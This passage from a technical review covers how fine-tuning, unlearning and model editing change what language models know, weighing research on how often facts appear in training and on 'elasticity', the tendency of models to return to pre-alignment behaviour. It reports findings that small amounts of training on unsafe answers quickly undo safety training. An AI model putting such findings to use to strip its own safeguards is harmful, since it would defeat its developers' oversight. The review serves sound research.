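Of the three methods, only reinforcement learning needs existing variation, as natural selection does. Suppose it samples 64 letters at each step and rewards those that contain "Kind regards". If the model writes the phrase in 10% of letters, nearly every batch will include at least one example. At 0.1%, only about 6% of batches will. In the rest, every letter gets the same score, so the model learns nothing.

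The two processes also have similar mathematics. *The Hive Mind is a Single Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2024) points out that sampling an action from a model's probabilities is equivalent to picking a random individual from a population in which each type's share equals the probability of the corresponding action. A model that writes "Kind regards" in one letter in ten is like a population in which one animal in ten carries a new variant.

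For one very simple learning rule, the match with natural selection is exact. After each answer, the learner moves its probabilities towards that answer by a fraction equal to the reward. If the new answer has probability *q* and earns a small reward *s*, and the old one earns nothing, then *q* rises by *s*(1 − *q*) each time the learner samples the new answer and otherwise stays the same. The average change is therefore *sq*(1 − *q*), the same as for a gene with a small advantage *s*. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) credits Börgers and Sarin with a 1997 theorem showing that this kind of learning generally follows the equations of selection when the steps are very small.

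Ordinary policy-gradient training, the basis of most reinforcement learning on language models, is similar to selection but not identical. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) derives the update for any number of options. If option *i* has probability *w*ᵢ and reward *r*ᵢ, and the average reward is *R̄*, the score from which the model computes that option's probability changes at the rate *w*ᵢ(*r*ᵢ − *R̄*). Under selection, the probability itself changes at that rate. According to the paper, policy-gradient training matches selection if it uses the "natural gradient", a version of gradient ascent that measures a step by how much it changes the model's probabilities rather than its parameters.

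The difference matters most when the alternative is rare. A variant that starts at 0.1% takes about three times as long to reach half the population as one that starts at 10% under selection, but 76 times as long under the plain policy gradient. Ignoring the effects of chance, rarity is therefore a bigger handicap in this kind of reinforcement learning than in evolution.

*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) simulated a learner choosing from a fixed set of actions in a single situation. From an unlucky starting point, the learner spent about 8 million iterations near an inferior choice before escaping. It escaped much faster when it received a bonus for keeping its choices varied. A developer can also fine-tune on a few examples of the new answer first, so that reinforcement learning has something to reward.

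### What one parameter leaves out

The model takes a fact's confidence margin as given and doesn't derive it from the training data. One could guess the margin by applying the fine-tuning rule to pretraining. Starting from even odds, 112 exposures to a single answer (the count for Kendare Blake and her novel) would give a margin of 4.7, and 18,399,078 exposures (the count for Paris and France) would give 16.7. Fine-tuning would then need 5.7 units to bring the first fact back to even odds and 17.7 units for the second. The second fact would be about three times as hard to change, despite having 164,000 times as many exposures. With gradient ascent, it would be 164,000 times as hard.

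That guess wrongly assumes that every mention trains the model on the same question and that no other text teaches a different answer. A fact that appears a million times alongside a common error could end up with a smaller margin than one that appears a hundred times with no competing answer. Models can also infer a fact from related ones, so the number of times two names occur together is at best a rough guide to how strongly a model has learned the fact that connects them.

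A real network also uses the same weights for many prompts. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, derive a formula for whole answers that accounts for this. It contains the same *q*(1 − *q*) factor, where *q* is now the probability that an unfinished answer will turn out to be of the desired kind. The formula also contains a "kernel", which measures how much a training step on one text changes the model's predictions on another and so isn't needed with only one prompt and one parameter.

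The kernel accounts for both generalisation and side effects. If training on English business letters strongly affects French complaints, the new sign-off will appear there too. If it also affects how the model describes kindness, the developer has caused damage that the one-parameter model cannot represent. A trait with a small margin could therefore be harder to change without side effects than one with a large margin, if it shares more features with other traits.

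Developers also seldom use the plain updates in the table. Optimisers such as Adam divide each update by an estimate of its recent size, which in a one-parameter model would cancel most of gradient ascent's slow start. I expect this to help less in a large network, because examples with big errors still dominate a shared update. No optimiser lets reinforcement learning reinforce an answer the model never samples.

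### The compression account

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) makes a different prediction about how much of each stage of training survives the next. It starts from the fact that a model that predicts a dataset well can also be used to store it compactly. A text to which the model gives probability *p* takes about −log₂ *p* bits to encode, so a text with probability 1/8 takes three bits. The compression rate is the encoded length divided by the original length.

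They then treat a model's training as three datasets sharing one compressor: a large dataset for pretraining, a smaller one for alignment (training meant to make the model safe or helpful), and a much smaller one for later fine-tuning. Their theorem predicts that as the third dataset grows, the compression rates of the first two change at speeds inversely proportional to their sizes. If a developer pretrained a model on a trillion tokens and aligned it on a billion, further fine-tuning should shift its fit to the alignment data about a thousand times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data.

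Ji and colleagues call this property "elasticity" and compare it to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker spring further. They formally define a model as elastic with respect to an alignment dataset if some simple procedure, using far less data than the alignment did, can return the model to within a fixed distance of its behaviour before alignment.

The one-parameter model meets that definition too. Going from even odds to 99.9% takes 1,005 units of training on "Best regards", and going back takes 7.9 units of training on "Kind regards". The model has no pretraining data to be pulled towards, so quick reversal alone is weak evidence for such a pull.

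The theorem also rests on strong assumptions. The proof represents each dataset as a tree of possible responses written in zeros and ones, and assumes that a larger model can capture the tree to a greater depth. It assumes that all three datasets have the same heavy-tailed distribution of probabilities, which Ji and colleagues name as their main theoretical limitation. The theorem describes a model trained on all three datasets together, but developers train on them in sequence, so it doesn't show whether the order matters.

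The derivation also has problems. The formula for the normalised compression rate makes larger values better, but the text beneath it says that smaller is better. The proof drops a term as large as the result when working out the rate for the larger dataset. The theorem's claims about which way the rates move are therefore unreliable, and the predicted dependence on size needs support from experiments.

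### Tests of elasticity

Ji and colleagues' first experiment tested whether it is easier to move a model back towards its pretrained state than further away. They fine-tuned three Llama models on each of three datasets, saved three checkpoints from each run, and collected each checkpoint's answers to new prompts. Then they trained earlier checkpoints on the answers of later ones (forward) and later checkpoints on the answers of earlier ones (backward). The training loss was lower in the backward direction in all 27 comparisons, with gaps from 0.0002 to 0.0961. But the loss also depends on how predictable the answers are, so if earlier checkpoints write more predictable text, the backward loss would be lower even without any resistance to alignment.

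In a second experiment, Ji and colleagues trained Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of a desired behaviour, either positive film reviews or safe replies, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models that had seen more of the desired examples scored better at first, but their scores fell faster and ended up lower. The decline then levelled off. They saw the same pattern on the film reviews when they used a preference-training method for the second stage, and when they swapped the order of the positive and negative data.

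The one-parameter model can't produce that result, because if two copies start with different margins and get the same training, the one that starts ahead stays ahead. So something other than the margin must differ between Ji and colleagues' models. The result is also hard to reconcile with the spring picture, in which a larger alignment dataset should act as a stiffer spring. Ji and colleagues explain that the more heavily trained models had moved further from the pretrained distribution and so reverted more strongly.

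The initial fall was also faster in larger models (Qwen models of 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters) and in models with more pretraining (versions of TinyLlama trained on 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens). Both trends fit the idea that pretraining exerts a pull. But none of these experiments tested whether the effect is inversely proportional to dataset size, so the thousandfold difference in the example above remains a prediction.

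Later work supports the quick return but complicates the explanation. When Huang and colleagues trained models to be safe and then trained them on unsafe answers, the models rapidly returned to their starting behaviour, however long the safety training had lasted. A few steps of training on harmless data also largely undid training that had made models misbehave. Bad behaviour added by fine-tuning seems to be as easy to reverse as good behaviour, at least on these tests.

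The variety of the training data mattered too. Huang and colleagues taught models to refuse harmful requests using one of four sets of responses: one fixed sentence, ten stock refusals, ordinary safe answers, or safe answers rewritten in ten styles. The models started from the same safety rate, but those trained on the narrower sets lost their safety faster. All four sets used the same prompts, so the difference is hard to explain by dataset size alone.

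The narrower sets also did worse when the second stage used general instructions instead of unsafe answers. This is a better test of a pull back towards earlier behaviour, because general instructions don't directly teach the opposite of the safety training. The test is imperfect because the models had already trained on the same collection of instructions before their safety training, so the second stage partly repeated that earlier training.

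Huang and colleagues also found that training leaves traces in a model even after later training has returned its behaviour to the starting point. In one run, the base model gave the safe answers an average log-probability of −1.376 per token. After 128 steps of safety training, followed by enough unsafe training to cancel its effect on behaviour, the figure was −1.152. After 1,024 steps and the same kind of reversal, it was −1.041. Models with more of the earlier training also relearned the behaviour faster. A pull towards pretraining can't by itself explain why the traces depend on how long the cancelled training lasted.

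Their theory assumes that the kernel stays roughly stable, which they expect during limited fine-tuning but not during pretraining. They couldn't measure the theory's two opposing forces directly in a large model. The theory also doesn't predict how a trait's exposure frequency in pretraining affects its margin or its links to other traits, so researchers have to test this by varying the frequency.

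## Experiments that vary how often a fact appears in training

Krishnan and colleagues trained small models on invented biographies, controlling how often each one appeared. They also applied unlearning to real facts in OLMo-7B, but there they could only count how often each fact had appeared in training. The experiment with invented biographies is better evidence that frequency itself matters, although the real facts are closer to what a developer would want to change.

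### Invented biographies

The researchers made up 10,000 people, each with a name, birthday, birth city, university, major, employer, employer's city and pronoun. They turned each person's details into a six-sentence biography, with 50 possible templates for each sentence. They also wrote six questions per person, such as which company the person worked for.

They then split the people into two halves. The models trained on both biographies and questions for the first half, but only on biographies for the second. To answer questions about people in the second half, the models therefore had to apply the question format learned from the first half to facts learned from the biographies. The second half included a frequent group (whose biographies appeared ten times as often), a rare group of the same size, and a group for measuring side effects.

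Four models with the GPT-2 design, from 20 million to 210 million parameters, trained on this material for 100 passes. They learned to complete the biographies almost perfectly. On questions they hadn't trained on, their answers scored about 80% for word overlap with the correct ones. They learned to answer questions about the frequent group sooner, but by the end the groups scored about the same. Even the rare biographies came up in every pass, so the experiment compares facts the models had learned well with facts they had seen ten times more often.

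To unlearn one attribute, such as the employer, the researchers trained on the questions about it for either the frequent or the rare group, with a retain loss on the same questions about other people. They used no biographies at this stage. If *p* is the probability of the correct answer and |*y*| is its length in tokens, the three forget losses are:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ascent}} = \ln p \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{SimNPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\ln\sigma\!\left(-\frac{\beta}{|y|}\ln p\right) \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{refusal}} = -\ln p_{\text{IDK}}$$

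Here σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ), β is 0.1, and *p*_IDK is the probability of "I don't know". SimNPO's other setting was zero in these runs. Gradient ascent pushes ln *p* down equally hard however low it already is. SimNPO's push, found by differentiating its loss, is (2/|*y*|) σ((β/|*y*|) ln *p*). This fades towards zero as the answer becomes unlikely, so SimNPO has a natural stopping point. Both methods start slowly on an answer that the model is nearly certain of, as in the one-parameter model.

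The paper tested forgetting by asking the model the questions again and by giving it the start of a biography to see whether it filled in the right detail. When the 20-million-parameter model unlearned employers by gradient ascent, its accuracy on the questions fell well below 20% for both groups, at a similar pace. But it kept about 20 percentage points more of its accuracy at completing biographies for the frequent group than for the other.

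Whether frequency mattered therefore depended on the test. On the training questions, a tenfold difference in exposure had almost no effect. This makes sense because the model had not previously been trained on the questions for either group and had answered both about equally well. The extra exposure had come from the biographies, and the frequent facts were more resistant to change there.

Krishnan and colleagues found the same pattern at all four model sizes, when averaging over four attributes, and with both SimNPO and gradient ascent. Larger models also kept more of their ability to complete the biographies while losing the ability to answer the questions.

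Refusal training was the exception. Biography completion never fell below 98% for either group, so by this test refusal training removed neither frequent nor rare facts, and the result can't show whether one kind is easier to remove. The researchers think completion stayed high because "I don't know" never appeared in pretraining, so the models simply memorised it as a response to the questions.

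A weakness of the design is that frequent facts appeared in more wordings as well as more often, because the researchers drew new templates for the extra copies of a biography. Either difference could have helped the facts survive in biography completion. Comparing ten copies of one biography with ten rewordings of it could separate the two effects.

### Real facts in OLMo-7B

For the real facts, the researchers used an instruction-tuned version of OLMo-7B. They collected questions about capitals, book authors and general facts from ZSRE, a benchmark of Wikipedia questions. They sorted each set by how often the two names in a fact occurred near each other in the pretraining data, then trained the model to unlearn up to 100 facts from either the top or the bottom third. They computed the retain loss on the middle third.

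| Facts | Median count, rare group | Median count, frequent group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | 4,897 | 1,749,344 | 357 |
| General facts | 226 | 185,913 | 823 |
| Book authors | 124 | 21,362 | 172 |

These ratios are between typical members of each group, and the gap is smaller between the groups' closest members. Oranjestad in Aruba, the most common "rare" capital, appeared with its country 44,341 times, about a fourteenth of the count for the least common "frequent" capital.

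The researchers again used two tests. In one, the model answered reworded versions of the questions. In the other, the prompt contained ten worked examples followed by a question and its correct answer, and the researchers compared the probabilities the model assigned to "True" and "False".

When other abilities declined by a similar amount, the model's generated answers declined less for frequent facts than for rare ones. When answers about frequent facts did decline as much, the true/false score stayed at 99% or above. For example, a model might no longer name Beijing when asked for the capital of China but still mark "Beijing" as correct.

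The true/false test is a bit too easy, since it presents only correct answers and a model biased towards "True" would do well on it. But five of the ten worked examples are labelled "False", which should reduce this bias. A general bias towards "True" would also have raised scores on the rare facts, yet those scores fell further.

The results are clearest for capitals and general facts. With gradient ascent, SimNPO and refusal training, the model forgot the rare facts faster and more thoroughly on both tests. The book results are less consistent. Krishnan and colleagues say in general that rare facts always fell lower on both tests. But when they describe the individual book experiments, they mention a difference only in generated answers for gradient ascent and only in the true/false test for refusal training, and they don't mention one for SimNPO. Books also had the smallest gap in exposure,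 so we would expect a weaker effect there if frequency matters.

Refusal training is informative here because it made the model forget, which it did not do in the biographies. Under the one-parameter model, supplying a new answer should shrink the effect of frequency but not eliminate it. Frequency did still have an effect in the OLMo results. They can't confirm that the effect shrank, because the researchers tuned each method separately and didn't compare the size of the effect between methods.

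The experiments also don't show how difficulty grows with frequency. Comparing two groups can't show whether difficulty rises in proportion to the count or with its logarithm, and for Paris and Kendare Blake those two possibilities differ by a factor of tens of thousands. Finding out which is right would require many groups, spaced evenly from rare to common, with the same unlearning settings.

*SHRED* (2026) observes that people usually want models to unlearn things like uncommon names and the dates of specific events, which lack broad support in the pretraining data. If rare facts are easier to unlearn, that is convenient for developers.

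### What else differs between famous and obscure facts

Models learn more related information about famous facts. OLMo will have read about embassies in Beijing, flights to Beijing and speeches by the government in Beijing, all of which make more sense if Beijing is the capital. Training against one question leaves most of this information intact, and the model may be able to infer the answer again from it. OLMo has less related information about Oranjestad. So the frequent capitals might be harder to unlearn because of this related information, even if the number of times a model reads "Beijing is the capital of China" doesn't matter much in itself.

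Models are also more confident about famous facts, and gradient ascent barely changes a very confident answer. Confidence is probably one of the ways frequency has its effect, so I wouldn't quite call it a confound. But measuring the model's confidence directly could predict how easily a fact can be changed better than frequency does.

The frequent and rare general facts also differ in kind. Three of the six frequent examples that Krishnan and colleagues give are about which continent a country is in, while two of the six rare examples are about which company published a video game. There are only a few continents, and "Africa" is the right answer to dozens of similar questions. The facts about capitals and book authors are better controlled in this respect.

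The counts are rough. The rare books include *The Tragedy of Othello, The Moor of Venice*, which was counted together with William Shakespeare only 128 times. Hardly anyone writes out the full title, so OLMo's training data must contain the fact far more often than that. Errors like this put some well-known facts into the rare group, which would normally make the measured effect of frequency too small. *LMEnt* (2025) tracks mentions of a person or thing however the text refers to it, and reports that this estimates a fact's frequency more accurately than matching strings.

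*LMEnt* also tested a 1-billion-parameter model every 20,000 steps during pretraining. The model recalled frequent facts better, but frequency alone didn't determine which facts it learned and forgot. When a fact first appeared in training may also have mattered.

The retain loss, which was meant to preserve the middle group, could also have protected the frequent group by accident if a model stores facts of similar fame in similar ways. For capitals and books, the middle group was much closer in frequency to the frequent group than to the rare one. A typical middle book had about a third of the count of a frequent book, but 60 times that of a rare one. Accidental protection can't fully explain why frequent facts survived better, because they also did so for general facts, where the middle group was closer in frequency to the rare group.

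The biographies avoid most of these problems. The researchers assigned the details at random, so people who appeared often were no more likely than people who appeared rarely to have a guessable employer or to turn up in other people's stories. They also knew the true counts. However, invented facts have few connections to anything else. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026), a paper on models that handle images as well as text, warns that success at unlearning synthetic facts may not carry over to real ones for this reason. It mainly criticizes the use of facts that researchers add by fine-tuning, because further fine-tuning can often reverse the addition. The biographies were in the training data from the start, so they imitate real knowledge better, though they are still much tidier than real knowledge.

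Together, the two halves make a decent case that frequency matters. Fame and connectedness can't explain the result for the biographies, and the result for OLMo doesn't depend on artificial biographies. It is still unclear how much of the large effect in OLMo comes from frequency itself rather than from what accompanies it, such as fame and connectedness.

### Editing facts that are equally frequent

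Holding frequency fixed is one way to see how much the other properties matter. In *Behemoth*, Iofinova and Alistarh (2026) built a training set out of artificial symbols, in which each fact links a subject to an object through one of six relationships. The basic version had 120,000 subjects, and a small model with 31 million parameters was trained on every fact 460 times. They changed facts with ROME, with ordinary fine-tuning, and with low-rank fine-tuning, which limits how complex the change to each weight matrix can be.

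How much the researchers tried to change made a big difference. Fine-tuning could change one fact, or make the same change to ten facts, with a simple update and little harm to the rest. (ROME, tested only on single facts, failed about 5% of the time.) Ten different changes needed a more complicated update. When the researchers tried to make the model forget a whole relationship by assigning every subject the same object, accuracy on everything else dropped from about 95% to between 70% and 80%. This surprised them because the model could in principle have learned to give one fixed reply without changing its stored facts. All of these facts appeared equally often in training, so frequency can't explain any of these differences.

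They also tested facts that depend on one another. In one version of the data, a subject's second relationship always had the same value as its first. Edits to the first relationship succeeded about as often as before, although the entrenchment argument implies that a fact is harder to change when other facts depend on it. ROME changed the first relationship every time but the second only about 90% of the time. Fine-tuning the whole model to forget the first relationship left the second almost unchanged.

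A third version used chains of facts, such as Mary works at a company, the company is in Springfield, and therefore Mary lives in Springfield. Changing the model's answer about which company Mary worked at almost never changed its answer about where she lived.

This is weaker evidence against entrenchment than it looks, because the model may never have made one fact depend on the other. With the chains, it could learn only about 80,000 subjects accurately, a third fewer than with independent facts. A model that worked out Mary's home from her employer would have had very little extra to store, so this model seems to have stored her home as a separate fact. Facts that always agree in the data aren't entrenched in the relevant sense if the model looks each of them up separately. Larger models trained on ordinary text might infer more facts instead of looking them up.

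*A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning* (2026) tries to predict how hard a fact is to unlearn by comparing the parts of the network that are active for that fact with those typical of easy and hard cases. The resulting score had almost no correlation with the length of the text (−0.02), so it isn't just a measure of length. It would be useful to know whether exposure frequency still helps predict difficulty after accounting for such a score.

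### Memorised text

Earlier research on memorisation reached a similar-sounding conclusion. Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, found that unlearning is harder for examples that an image classifier has memorised. According to Krishnan and colleagues, Bărbulescu and Triantafillou (2024) found the same for language models, using passages that GPT-Neo models had memorised word for word.

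It is tempting to count these as further evidence that common things are hard to unlearn, but memorised doesn't mean common. *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2025) gives the usual definition for a training example *i* with input *x* and label *y*:

$$\text{mem}(i) = \Pr[\text{correct on } x \text{ after training with } i] - \Pr[\text{correct on } x \text{ after training without } i]$$

A classifier might label a strange photograph of a cat correctly 95% of the time if the photograph was in its training data and 20% of the time if it wasn't. The photograph's score is the difference, 0.75. An ordinary photograph of a cat might score only 0.01, with figures of 99% and 98%, because the classifier can learn the same thing from thousands of other photographs. High scores tend to go to atypical examples, so by this measure unusual things are often hard to unlearn.

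The two findings are compatible because they concern different tasks. Zhao and colleagues wanted a model like one trained without the example, which is what a company needs when it has to honour a request to delete one document. Frequency makes this task easier because other examples teach the same fact. If one web page about Paris were missing from the data, the model would still identify Paris as the capital of France, so there would be nothing to unlearn. Krishnan and colleagues wanted to remove the fact itself, whichever of the 18 million passages it came from, and this is harder when the fact is frequent. A company faces this second task when it wants a piece of information removed from its model altogether.

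In *Unlearning in- vs. out-of-distribution data in LLMs under gradient-based methods*, Baluta, Lamblin and colleagues (2024) trained a 220-million-parameter model to translate between English and German, and added sets of sentence pairs to the training data once, ten times or 100 times. Before unlearning began, the model had memorised the more frequently repeated pairs more strongly. To check that this wasn't due to the particular sentences, they trained another model with the sets' frequencies swapped and got the same result.

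They gave strings of random characters the same treatment. After one pass of gradient ascent on the ordinary sentences, the model showed nearly no sign of having memorised them, but it had also become worse at translating. After one pass on the random strings, it still partly remembered them, and its translations hardly suffered. The sentences were therefore easier to remove than equally frequent random strings, but removing them did more damage. Unlearning the sentences that had appeared 100 times even weakened the model's memory of similar ones that had appeared once. If famous facts behave like the sentences, their connections to other knowledge should mostly lead to damage elsewhere when they are unlearned, and it would be harder to attribute the slow forgetting in OLMo to those connections. But translating a sentence and recalling a capital are different enough that I wouldn't rely on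 this comparison much.

### A 2026 test on famous and obscure people

Maharjan and Liu (2026), in *ShadowBench*, tried a newer model, Qwen3-8B, and NPO, the method that SimNPO simplifies. Their test describes a person without naming them and asks which of several other facts is about the same person. The model reasons in writing before it answers, so the researchers could also check whether it mentioned the name it was supposed to have forgotten. After unlearning, the results were:

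| Field | Famous: correct | Obscure: correct | Famous: name appears | Obscure: name appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | 64.9% | 90.0% | 92.2% | 0% |
| Tennis | 79.0% | 60.0% | 74.0% | 0% |
| Acting | 36.6% | 62.5% | 76.7% | 0% |

The model kept producing the famous names and never the obscure ones, which supports the frequency hypothesis. Its answers mostly count against the hypothesis, because facts about the obscure people survived better in two of the three fields. Maharjan and Liu suggest that the model reaches a famous person's facts through the name, while for obscure people it links one fact directly to another.

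I would put limited weight on either pattern. The figures for famous people in technology match those for Elon Musk alone, and percentages like 90.0 and 62.5 could come from as few as ten and eight questions. The measure of fame also combines Wikipedia page views, references and article length, rather than counting how often a person appears in Qwen's training data. It isn't clear how often the model named the obscure people before unlearning. If it rarely did, the zeros are weak evidence of forgetting.

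## Studies of popular and obscure facts in model editing

Most editing studies use models trained on ordinary text, with no control over how often each fact appeared. Researchers therefore edit many facts and look for what the hard-to-change ones have in common. They have examined a fact's popularity, the probability the model gives the new answer, the fact's connections to other facts, and where in the network the model seems to store it.

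Many of the success rates below come from GPT-2, GPT-J and Llama-2, which were released between 2019 and 2023, so the rates are a poor guide to how well editing works today. The differences in success rate between facts are more useful.

### Popular facts and reworded prompts

Ma and colleagues gave an early statement of the popularity effect and measured popularity in three ways. "Frequency" is the number of times people viewed the subject's Wikipedia page in a month. "Connection" is the number of links the subject has in Wikidata, a public database of facts. "Co-occurrence" is the number of two-step paths in Wikidata between the subject and the original answer, as when a novel and its author both link to the same publisher.

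These measures are all proxies for how often a fact appeared in the training data. Page views may be a fairly weak proxy. *LMEnt* compared several measures and found that the number of training passages mentioning both the subject and the answer tracked a model's accuracy better than page views did.

The facts came from CounterFact, a benchmark of edits that replace true facts with false ones. A typical edit changes the location of the Autonomous University of Madrid from Spain to Sweden. The direct prompt is a short unfinished sentence for the model to complete. An equivalent prompt keeps the subject's name but rewords the rest, often with unrelated text in front.

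Ma and colleagues found that ROME and MEMIT did well on direct prompts at every level of popularity, with only a slight decline for the most popular facts. The decline was much steeper on equivalent prompts. ROME's success on the most popular facts was about 14 points below its average when they sorted facts by page views, 21 points below when they sorted by connections, and 9 points below when they sorted by co-occurrence. The gaps for MEMIT were 11, 13 and 7 points.

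Across CounterFact edits to Llama-2-7B, MEMIT succeeded on 99.9% of direct prompts and 78.2% of equivalent ones. If its success on equivalent prompts were 13 points lower for the best-connected subjects, it would be roughly 65%. A researcher who used only direct prompts would have concluded that popularity hardly matters.

The gap was largest for both methods when facts were sorted by connections, so connections may matter more than fame. But famous subjects tend to have more connections, and sorting by one measure at a time can't separate the two effects. The kinds of fact may differ too, since famous subjects probably include more countries and companies than obscure ones.

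Popularity also affects how far to trust published success rates. Subjects in CounterFact and ZSRE, the two standard editing benchmarks, mostly had around 100 to 1,000 page views a month. Subjects in two widely used sets of trivia and search questions typically had 10,000 to 100,000. The benchmarks therefore mostly test edits to subjects people rarely ask about.

Models often don't know the facts that editing benchmarks ask them to change. Before editing, Llama-2-7B gave the true answer to 31.8% of the CounterFact prompts, or 57.0% when the prompt included worked examples. If the model never knew a fact, an edit doesn't have to overcome the old answer, so the benchmarks probably make editing look easier than it is.

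### Why rewording might hurt popular facts more

In ROME, the key determines how strongly an edit affects a new prompt. *Keys to Robust Edits* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) measured how much the key changes when the subject appears in a different form or context, using a similarity score that is 1 for the original key. Rephrasing the subject's name, for example from "Slovenia" to "Republic of Slovenia", generally reduced the score to less than 0.4. Adding a long unrelated passage produced scores between 0.2 and 0.9.

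They also derived a lower bound on how much an edit must change the stored value. The bound grows with the model's confidence margin before the edit plus the margin the editor wants for the new answer. The derivation assumes that the edited layer affects the output directly through a single attention layer, which greatly simplifies a real network.

Together with ROME's formula, this suggests why popularity might matter only after rewording. Let *m* be the old answer's margin before the edit, and *t* the new answer's margin on the direct prompt afterwards. The edit has shifted the log-odds by *m* + *t*. On a prompt whose key has similarity β to the original, ROME adds only β times the full change to the layer's output. If the effect on the log-odds shrinks in proportion, the new answer wins when

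$$\beta(m+t) > m, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \beta > \frac{m}{m+t}$$

For instance, suppose an editor aims for *t* = 5, and *m* is 2 for an obscure fact and 10 for a famous one (these numbers are invented). Both edits work perfectly on the direct prompt. After rewording, the edit holds only if the similarity is at least 0.29 for the obscure fact and 0.67 for the famous one. At a similarity of 0.5, the model would give the new answer about the obscure fact and the old answer about the famous one.

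This would produce the pattern that Ma and colleagues saw, in which success stayed nearly flat on direct prompts but fell steeply on equivalent ones. The explanation requires popular facts to have larger margins, which is plausible, but Ma and colleagues tested this only indirectly. Within most kinds of fact, popularity correlated only weakly (0.1 to 0.3) with whether Llama could recall the answer.

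One of their results fits this explanation less well. If edits to popular facts failed because the old answer outweighed the new one, the old answer should keep appearing on equivalent prompts. After MEMIT's edits, it appeared only 2.0% of the time, although about 22% of those prompts failed to produce the new answer. The old answers were rare partly because Llama hadn't known many of them. But in most of the failures the model gave neither answer, and the formula doesn't cover those cases.

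### How improbable the new answer is

The margin depends on the probabilities of both the old answer and the new one. A model could assign a high probability to Paris as the capital of France and still assign a higher probability to Lyon than to Tuesday, so the margin would differ between those two replacements.

Ge, Rudzicz and Zhu (2024), in *How Well Can Knowledge Edit Methods Edit Perplexing Knowledge?*, tested whether the new answer's probability before an edit predicts the edit's success. They correlated the negative logarithm of this probability, which they call "perplexingness", with the same quantity after the edit. A positive correlation means that answers that were less probable before editing tended to remain less probable afterwards.

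They edited 2,000 CounterFact facts in each of three models, then repeated the test on 198 facts about categories, such as that a British Shorthair is a kind of cat. In each cell below, the first figure is the correlation for CounterFact and the second is the correlation for the category facts.

| Method | GPT2-Large | GPT2-XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning one layer | 0.48 / 0.89 | 0.16 / 0.86 | 0.20 / 0.45 |
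| Low-rank fine-tuning | 0.24 / 0.89 | 0.32 / 0.86 | 0.20 / 0.76 |
| ROME | 0.29 / 0.17 | 0.26 / 0.15 | 0.06 / 0.08 |
| MEMIT | 0.64 / 0.58 | 0.49 / 0.38 | 0.08 / −0.02 |

All twelve CounterFact correlations are statistically significant, but they vary a lot in size. The squared correlation, which is the share of the variation accounted for, is 41% for MEMIT on GPT2-Large but less than 1% for either ROME or MEMIT on GPT-J. GPT-J is the largest of the three models, so the relationship might be weaker still for these methods in today's much larger models, but three old models aren't enough to tell.

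Ge and colleagues also looked at the probability of the original answer and found no significant correlation with editing success. This seems to count against the idea that confident knowledge resists editing, but it is less surprising given how the margin is calculated. The margin grows by 0.8 if the old answer's probability rises from 40% to 90%, but by 6.9 if the new answer's probability falls from 1% to 0.001%. The new answer's probability can therefore easily account for most of the differences in margin between facts.

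The category facts were meant to test whether general knowledge is harder to change than specific knowledge. Each of 99 chains supplied one specific edit, such as reclassifying a British Shorthair as a kind of dog, and one abstract edit, such as reclassifying a cat as a kind of plant. The abstract edits were less probable in all three models but significantly less effective in only three of the twelve combinations of method and model: ROME on GPT2-XL, and MEMIT on the two GPT-2 models.

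With either kind of fine-tuning, the abstract edits did no worse. The significance test was one-sided, testing only for a disadvantage, so the *p*-values of about 0.96 to 0.99 for fine-tuning the GPT-2 models suggest that the abstract edits did slightly better. Yet improbability correlated most strongly with failure under fine-tuning. A fact's place in the hierarchy is therefore not a reliable proxy for its improbability, even though the two are related.

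### How often the old and new answers appeared

*LMEnt* comes closest to measuring how exposure frequency affects editing. Its 1-billion-parameter model was trained only on Wikipedia, so the researchers could count the training steps that mentioned a subject together with its true answer or with a proposed false one.

They made each edit in the prompt, without changing any weights. The prompt stated the new fact and then repeated the sentence without the answer, as in "The capital of France is Rome. The capital of France is", and the edit succeeded if the model continued with "Rome". They tried up to 50 false answers for each question, using only questions that the model had answered correctly at some point in training. They counted an association as weak if it appeared in 1 to 10 training steps and strong if it appeared in at least 100.

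The model switched to a false answer more easily when the subject had rarely appeared with the true answer, and this had the largest effect. It also switched more easily when the subject had rarely appeared with the false answer.

Both results appear to conflict with those of Ge and colleagues, who found that the old answer's probability had no effect and that editing worked better when the new answer was more probable. The difference in method could explain the disagreement about the old answer. ROME searches for a change large enough to make the new answer more probable than the old one, so it can make a larger change when the fact is well established. A sentence in the prompt isn't adjusted this way, so a strong association can override it.

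A false statement doesn't become probable just because its subject and the new answer often appear together. Wikipedia mentions France and Rome together in many contexts but hardly ever says that Rome is the French capital, and a model trained on a lot of text about both may assign that claim a lower probability. The subject's fame could also explain the result, because a subject that appears with a false answer in at least 100 training steps must itself appear in at least 100. The strongly associated pairs therefore exclude the most obscure subjects.

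Instability during training also helped predict how easily a fact could be edited. The researchers counted how often the model's answer to a question switched between right and wrong across six checkpoints. Facts with more switches were easier to edit at the end. This fits the idea that weakly held facts are easier to change, and a developer with access to checkpoints could measure instability without counting anything in the training data.

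Prompt-based edits are at best a rough guide to weight edits, because the two fail in different ways. Ma and colleagues tested a more elaborate prompt-based method on Llama-2-7B, and it gave the new answer on 98.0% of equivalent prompts, far more than MEMIT did. When the user expressed doubt, its success rate fell to 1.3%, compared with 24.2% for MEMIT.

### Where the model stores the fact

ROME edits layers chosen by a method called causal tracing. The method first runs a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and records the network's internal activity. It then runs the prompt again with enough random noise added to the subject's name to obscure it. In one example, this reduces the probability of "Seattle" from 92.3% to 0.1%. Finally, it restores the recorded activity in a few neighbouring layers and measures how much of the lost probability returns. A large recovery suggests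 that those layers carry the fact.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether edits work best in the layers where the fact appears to be stored. They took 652 facts that GPT-J already knew, edited each one at several layers, and compared each edit's success with the tracing result for that fact and layer.

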